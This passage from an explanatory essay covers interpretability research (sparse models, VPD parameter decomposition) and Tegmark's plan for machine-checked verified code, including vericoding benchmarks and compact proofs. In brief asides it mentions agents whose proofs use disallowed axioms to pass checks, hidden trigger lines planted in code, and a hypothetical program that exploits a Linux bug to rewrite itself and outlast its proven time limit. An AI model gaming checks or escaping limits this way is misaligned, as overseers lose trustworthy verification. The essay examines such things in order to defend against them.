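They would prefer to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. In a first attempt, they trained a four-block sparse model alongside a four-block dense model. At each step, a small translator called a bridge converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. The training rewards keeping the predictions the same when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

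The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they took the number that represents the type of quotation mark and set it to the value it has for a single mark. They used the bridge to translate this change for the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

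The dense model therefore has something that corresponds to the sparse model's variable, but it may not compute or use it through equally few connections. Dense models of similar ability also make the mistake with long lists, and the two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Both results suggest that the models have learned similar methods, but two programs can use the same method even if only one keeps it in a separate module.

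### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Other researchers leave the model as it is and try to split its weights into parts. The first version of this method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (early 2025), needed too much computing power and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method more robust and reduced the computing power it needed, then used it on slightly larger but still very small models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a complete language model with 67 million weights and four blocks, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

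Their method, called VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each piece measures how strongly its input points in the direction $v_c$ and outputs that amount in the direction $u_c$. Any matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method searches for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces for any given token. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs.

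The most important condition is that the other pieces should be removable in any combination. Suppose one piece raises the score of "cat" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a simple test, even though removing either alone would change the prediction. VPD therefore uses an adversary to search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage, and trains the split to withstand that removal. This condition also rules out giving every text its own piece, which would turn the program into a lookup table.

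VPD left out the embedding matrices and split the remaining 24 into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needs 205. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the pieces reproduce the model by its loss, and by how far the original model's training had got when it reached the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
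| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The last row corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 15 to 19 or 20. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 did about as well on the same measure of training, but it replaced only one layer of that model, while VPD splits every block. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

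The adversary does more damage. With 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, it changes the predictions noticeably, but the model's text isn't complete nonsense. With 320 steps, it finds combinations that destroy the predictions entirely. Some of the pieces that VPD marks as unnecessary must therefore matter to the model in some way. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good split has to withstand every possible attack, but they would like theirs to withstand more.

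In one respect, the pieces are better candidates for parts of a program than a dictionary's features are. The number of features depends on the dictionary's size, but VPD used between about 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly stricter count) when Bushnaq and colleagues gave it anywhere from half to four times the usual number.

However, the split doesn't make the model shorter. An attention piece has 1,536 numbers and an MLP piece has 3,840, so 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace.

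### Fourteen pieces or 158

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket. After `< u , v`, it gives `>` a probability of 55%. A search for pieces that only had to reproduce this prediction kept 14. When the pieces also had to withstand the adversary, the search kept 158.

Many of the 158 pieces have a recognisable function. Some respond to opening brackets in general and others specifically to angle brackets, and attention in three layers carries this information forward. Two MLP pieces determine which kind of bracket the model closes. Without them, the probability of `>` falls to 5%, and the model gives other closing marks a higher probability. But the researchers couldn't work out what one of the attention pieces responds to, and they say the whole graph is far more intricate than the short version suggests.

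The same thing happened with "The princess lost her crown". Six pieces were enough to predict "her", but when the adversary could interfere with the others, the probability of "her" fell from 90% to less than 0.05%. Interference affected the larger graph, which had 150 pieces, much less. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small. Gao and colleagues' search also tests only one way of switching off the rest of the network, so the nine connections for closing a quotation mark may leave out something the model uses.

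Some pieces seem to be reusable, like functions in ordinary software. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" contains 95 of the 150 pieces from the princess graph, including those that respond to "lost" and prepare for a pronoun. It lacks the pieces that carry the information that a princess is female.

The parts don't follow the network's visible structure, though. In the attention layer the researchers studied most closely, every query and key piece they plotted was spread over several heads. A Python program that describes one head at a time, like those of Hayes and colleagues, could therefore split one function into fragments and mix each with pieces of other functions.

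An engineer can test whether a part is separate by changing it and checking whether everything else still works. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece of a model that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, and rewrote its output so that the model would predict a surprised face, `:o`. The edit worked, but it also changed other predictions. A conventional method, which retrained a small part of the model on 947 examples, did the same job with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so most other edits would probably be harder.

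### From pieces to modules

Sparse training gives the cleaner parts, but it requires building a model to have them. Splitting weights works on a model as it is, but the model in Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment is about 15,000 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. Results from 2026 have narrowed this gap somewhat. VPD can now handle a whole language model, though a small one. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models describe them as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, so ordinary models may be less tangled than researchers assumed. But Drori's work and the 158 pieces for one bracket suggest that the most attractive circuits are partly a product of lenient tests.

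More complicated behaviour presumably involves more pieces. Commenting on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which must take far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour, and that some complex behaviour may have no simple description. They suggest studying a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, instead of explaining a whole frontier model.

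VPD also depends on a weak form of modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate. Their model uses 205 pieces per token, which suggests that the assumption holds there. But a program that uses little of its code on each run can still be hard to divide if every run uses a different combination. The 205 pieces form about 21,000 pairs, and the 10,000 pieces in the whole model form 50 million (last row of the table of functions). The graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular text, but not the rule that connects them, so the graphs alone are not enough to run the model. Early measurements suggest that the rules within the MLPs are simpler than they might have been.

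If a frontier model were again split into pieces containing about as many numbers in total as its weights, and its residual stream had 10,000 entries, there would be between 20 and 50 million pieces. Six levels of modules, with 20 parts in each module, would be enough to organise them. Experiments so far have mostly studied the lowest level. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces into larger components, but they rarely used it and hadn't tuned it carefully, and it can't recognise pieces that work together at different positions in a text. In the bracket example, it did group two pieces from one attention layer with one from another, all of which respond to opening angle brackets.

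## Tegmark's proposal: code that is checked by machine and not read

Nobody has yet sorted the pieces of a large language model into modules that a person could read. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro think this may not matter, because people could trust a program without reading it. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose having AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms and then express them as ordinary software with a mathematical proof attached. The proof shows that the software meets a specification, a formal statement of what it must or must not do. A small program checks the proof, and people run only software whose proof passes. The idea of attaching proofs to code dates from George Necula's 1998 thesis, but early uses covered only simple properties, such as never treating text as a number.

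Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software people end up using will generally not be a neural network, because they consider networks too messy to verify. They argue that networks are better for learning, because training can improve their weights in small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. This is plausible for addition, where a few lines of code do better than GPT-J's thousands of neurons. It is less clear for a model that consists of millions of small rules, because those rules may be the only algorithm there is to extract.

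They suggest two ways to get the code. A model could write it directly, or a second AI system with full access to the model's weights could extract it, though only the second method is decompilation.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk given in November, Tegmark (2025) restated the plan with more emphasis on the first way. He wants people to stop deploying their most powerful networks and use them to produce verified software instead. He says that if a researcher invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people ask for the code and verify it rather than sending the researcher up to steer.

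### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In a toy system, suppose that the first line is always 1, and that each new line must be either double the previous line or 3 more than it. This list proves that the system can reach 100:

```
1, 4, 8, 11, 22, 25, 50, 100
```

A reader can check the seven-step proof by confirming seven small sums. Finding it by blind trial could take up to 128 attempts, since each step offers two choices. A 70-step proof would take only ten times as long to check, but a blind search would face $2^{70}$ candidates, more than a billion trillion.

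Real proof systems have more rules, but checking works the same way. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python that can handle all of mainstream mathematics. Its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An invalid step fails the check no matter who wrote the proof, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark grants that the code and the proof may both be too long to read, but a person can read the 300-line checker in an hour.

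A milestone makes the search much easier. If someone knew which number the 70-step list reached halfway, two searches of $2^{35}$ candidates each would be enough, or about 69 billion candidates in total. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on a similar reduction. Programmers divide large programs into functions, so an AI system could prove facts about each function and then combine them. But if a decompiled model isn't divided into modules, proofs about it will be harder to find and its code will be harder to read.

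Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is safe enough. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. Even if this is right in principle, the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, and Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that verifying transformers can be that hard in the worst case. A failed search for a proof is therefore little evidence that a system is unsafe.

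### Verified code from a specification

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested how well language models can write code with proofs. Their term "vericoding" means generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", which generates code that may contain bugs from a description in ordinary language.

One of their tasks is to add two numbers written as lists of bits, with the smallest place first, so `[0, 1, 1]` means 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. In simplified notation, the specification is:

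```
if v1 and v2 contain only 0s and 1s, then
    add(v1, v2) contains only 0s and 1s, and
    value(add(v1, v2)) = value(v1) + value(v2)
```

The model has to write the function `add` and prove that it meets these conditions for lists of every length. Given 6 and 3, for example, the function must return a list worth 9, such as `[1, 0, 0, 1]`. It can carry digits, as the adder that MIPS extracted does, or use any other method.

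The proof covers every input, so it rules out rare triggers that tests tend to miss. If the model inserted a line that gave a wrong answer for one pair of hundred-bit numbers, random tests would almost certainly never find it, but the proof would fail, revealing the problem without anyone having to read the code.

The guarantee covers only the properties in the specification. Without the specification's last line, a function that always returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list contains nothing other than 0s and 1s.

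The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus (a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust) leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more explicit steps. The researchers gave each of nine models five attempts on most tasks and showed it the error messages after each failure. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. Most tasks require one function, and a typical solution takes fewer than 100 lines.

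In his talk, Tegmark also cites a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on an easier task, in which a model only has to prove that existing Dafny code is correct. The 68% is for one model, but the 96% is for several models combined. The best single model reached 89%.

Scores have continued to rise. Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with the original procedure and no reasoning before it answered. When Yao let it reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of theorems, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. Its score on arithmetic with large numbers, the group that includes the adder, rose from 9.7% to 87.1%. Yao considers the benchmark nearly saturated, though he left out several groups of Lean tasks because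 of how their authors had obtained the specifications.

Whole projects are harder than single functions. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 small software projects to implement and prove correct, with an average of about 17 functions and 63 specifications each. The best agent completed 27 of them, and ten were not completed by any agent. On the unsolved projects, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of proving shared results they could reuse. Sometimes they rewrote one function in a way that broke proofs elsewhere.

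A high score can also include proofs that rely on disallowed axioms, or starting assumptions. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent solved all 100 tasks in a set of software proofs under the benchmark's own rules, but only 96 passed a stricter check that rejected such proofs. In the toy system, anyone who could add 50 as a starting line would reach 100 in one step. A short checker is therefore trustworthy only if people also control which axioms it accepts.

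None of these experiments translates a network's weights. That is fine for someone who needs an adder, but it doesn't help an inspector who has to decide whether the model itself is safe to use.

### How much a network can put into code

Tegmark's plan can replace a network only to the extent that the network's knowledge can be put into code. He points out that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence. If he is right, a superintelligent system would be very good at putting what it knows into code, and people could use its discoveries without running it.

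Models have become better at writing code. GPT-4 Turbo solved only about half of the simple MIPS tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 wrote code for nearly all of Yao's tasks and proved it correct. For this purpose, a model's account of its own method doesn't need to be accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method of addition as the one taught in school, which it doesn't actually use. The school method is still better to export than the real one, because it makes a short, exact program that someone can prove correct.

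However, people already had short programs for all of these tasks. The conjecture is also about the fraction of a model's skills that it can put into code, and a more intelligent model has more skills in total. Suppose one model can put 10 of its 100 skills into code, and its successor can do so for 50 of 1,000. The successor exports five times as many skills, but the fraction has fallen from 10% to 5%. No one seems to have published a measurement of this fraction for any model.

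The chess study gives a reason for doubt. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's examples that even the researchers struggled to put into words. If a very capable system's most valuable knowledge is similarly hard to express, what it can turn into code may be the knowledge people need least.

Researchers could test the conjecture by asking successive models to write programs, without neural networks, for tasks that the models do well themselves. For example, a model that detects pedestrians in 99% of the photographs that contain them might write a program that detects them in 60%. If this gap narrowed with each generation of models, across many kinds of task, that would be good evidence for the conjecture.

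Timing is also a problem, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. A model may need to match people at every kind of task before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. A second AI system could extract the code without the first having to explain itself, but the methods for doing this are still weak. In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a LessWrong post, Mayer (2023) objects that people can extract only very simple algorithms, far short of what models can do. Extraction has improved since then, but the methods that produce complete programs have worked only on very small networks.

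### Proofs about trained weights

Researchers can also prove something about a trained network directly, without translating it into a program. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small transformers. Each one reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The models have one attention head, no MLPs and 32 numbers at each position, and on average they get 99.92% of all possible inputs right. The researchers wanted to find out how little computation they needed to prove a lower limit on this accuracy.

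They first worked out how the models do it. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for `7 41 12 40` the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument, which people wrote, shows that for any model of this design, the result of the calculation can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. The calculation then gives a figure for one particular model. It is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

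| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first is the brute-force proof, which runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. It requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as the vocabulary and the length of the input grow. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens.

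The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the input `5 12 40 9`, the combined effect of 5 and 12 lies between the effects of two 5s and two 12s. If the model is right on simpler lists such as `5 5 40 9` and `12 12 40 9`, it must also be right on the original. These simpler lists contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer of them. The proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, but its guarantee is lower because it counts the original as a failure if the model fails on any of the simplified lists.

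The shortest proofs don't check even the combinations of three numbers. They split the calculation into parts and assume the worst about each, which can be very pessimistic. Suppose a model's margin of safety is the sum of two parts. The parts are 1 and 9 when the largest number is 10, and 9 and 1 when it is 50. The margin is 10 in both cases, but adding the worst value of each part gives 1 + 1 = 2. Gross and colleagues knew which quantities mattered to each part, so they could regroup the sum to avoid most of this loss. Regrouping raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

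All four guarantees hold for the same models, which get 99.92% of inputs right. The weaker guarantees prove less of that accuracy. Even the 95.3% guarantee allows a model to be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a rare trigger could be among them. To rule one out, a proof would have to cover every input, as the proof for the verified adder does.

### Short proofs depend on understanding

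Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs relied on a fuller explanation of the model. To measure this, they counted how many quantities an explanation leaves unspecified. The count falls from about a billion for the brute-force proof to about 16,000 for the second proof and 8,000 for the third. The parts of the proofs that they couldn't shorten mostly dealt with parts of the model that they couldn't explain. For example, they knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do this, so they had to multiply out the matrices responsible.

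More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some proofs treat the head's attention as following a single pattern that depends only on the size of a number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was usually higher for models that fitted this pattern more closely.

Tegmark's plan therefore still requires some understanding of the model. A machine can check a proof that nobody understands, but finding a short proof requires an explanation of why the model works that is much shorter than the list of its inputs. An AI system could find this explanation, which might be one that no person has ever learned. But if some behaviour consists of special cases with nothing in common, any proof about it has to go through them one at a time. Many such cases would make a decompiled program harder to verify as well as harder to read.

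### Noise without a pattern

Even a good explanation of a model leaves some of its computation unexplained. In these transformers, the head's attention depends on a product of four matrices. One pattern in the product, attending to larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, and the rest looks like noise. Multiplying the matrices in full would confirm that the noise is small, but it takes many operations. Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

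Random errors tend to cancel, but a proof can't assume this without justification. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about ±10, but to ±100 in the worst case. If a worst-case bound overestimated the error tenfold at each of twelve blocks, the proof would have to allow for a trillion times the typical error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a network. They suggest arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case. Such arguments might work for much larger models, but they would lack the certainty that makes proof attractive against an adversary.

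Gross and colleagues' models had no MLPs, but later work extends these methods to other parts of a network and other kinds of claim. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies small models in which MLPs do clock-like arithmetic, and explains the MLPs as a form of numerical integration. Earlier researchers had described such an MLP by running every possible input, which is impossible for larger inputs and gives little insight.

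*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that provably match the model across a region of inputs, even when the activity outside the circuit varies within set limits. This addresses the weakness that Drori and Bushnaq's group found in ordinary circuit searches. The experiments used image models, where a small change in brightness gives a nearby input, but words have no natural equivalent of such a change.

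In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), an automatic solver checks whether a circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated range. Applied to a decompiled program, this method could prove that the program matches the model across that range, where a sample test only measures how often they match, though the paper excludes whole language models from its aims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms in artificial transformers of up to four layers. It describes the work on finding the largest number as the closest earlier attempt. In its practical test, the certificates guide the pruning of a model with 1,218 weights, while a model with a trillion weights is about 800 million times larger.

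### Who reads the specification

Anyone can state exactly what it means to find the largest of four numbers, but critics of Tegmark's plan object that the requirements people care about most can't be stated so exactly. Mayer accepts that a specification is easy to write for a chess program or a theorem prover, which operates only under exact rules. But he asks how anyone would formally specify that a system must not kill people, when no one knows how to refer to a person in such a statement. Andrew Dickson similarly argued in 2024 that proving a program does no harm would first require a formal definition of harm, which nobody has.

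Much simpler ideas are also hard to specify formally. No one has a formal definition, in terms of pixels, of a picture that contains a pedestrian. The most accurate definition would probably be a trained network, and using it as the specification would mean relying on one unread network to check another.

A person also has to read the specification, because the checker can confirm only that the code satisfies it. Mayer expects a specification to be much shorter than the program on average, since it is easier to state what a correct answer is than how to reach it. This holds for the bit-list adder. But he also notes that programmers who write down a function's properties often end up writing the function again. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on verified step-by-step programs, includes a measure against specifications that give away the implementation. Reading such a specification could take as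 long as reading the code.

Mistakes are common even in short specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models had met the requirements as written, which weren't what people had intended. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified-code tasks in Lean, also had to consider whether the fault lay in the specification or elsewhere in the task.

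Machines can find some of these mistakes. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed several errors that manual review had missed. But a specification that is merely too weak contains no contradiction, so this method would not catch it. One of their specifications requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. On its own, this requirement would allow a program that also emptied every other account.

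Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is hard to formalise. They would start with narrower requirements, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials, which they think is quite easy to specify. People have already verified complete systems against detailed specifications, including the small operating system kernel seL4, but this took enormous effort. Tegmark said in 2025 that his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal.

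This is a good but incomplete reply. A proof of even one narrow property can eliminate a whole class of failures, but the system can still fail while that property holds. For example, a system proven to admit only users with valid credentials will still admit a thief with a stolen password. Mayer imagines a program with a proof that it always stops within a day. The program exploits a bug in Linux to rewrite itself and keeps running, because the proof covered the program but not the operating system it runs on.

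Some narrow properties can also be enforced without decompiling or otherwise inspecting the model. Tegmark and Omohundro describe devices, such as machines that make DNA, that would refuse any action without a proof that the action complies with fixed rules. An unreadable network could send the requests, and people would have to verify only the device and its rules. The device would still approve a dangerous request that its rules failed to cover.

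The rare trigger phrase is harder to rule out this way. The adder's specification fixes the right answer to every input, so a program proven to meet it cannot contain a trigger. But a language model is supposed to change its behaviour in response to what people write. To prove that it has no hidden trigger, an inspector would have to state formally which changes are acceptable, and this leads back to the problem of defining harm.

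### Theorems checked before people absorb them

Mathematics suits this approach because a short statement can have a long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but its proof is more than a hundred pages long. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. A computer can check the Lean proofs long before mathematicians understand the ideas in them. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

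Even here, someone has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the theorem that the manuscript claims to prove. A valid proof can still concern an easier problem, for example because the formal statement includes an extra assumption. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which presents machine-checked theorems about what a one-layer transformer can compute, Lean checks every proof, and a human expert compares each formal statement with the claim in ordinary language.
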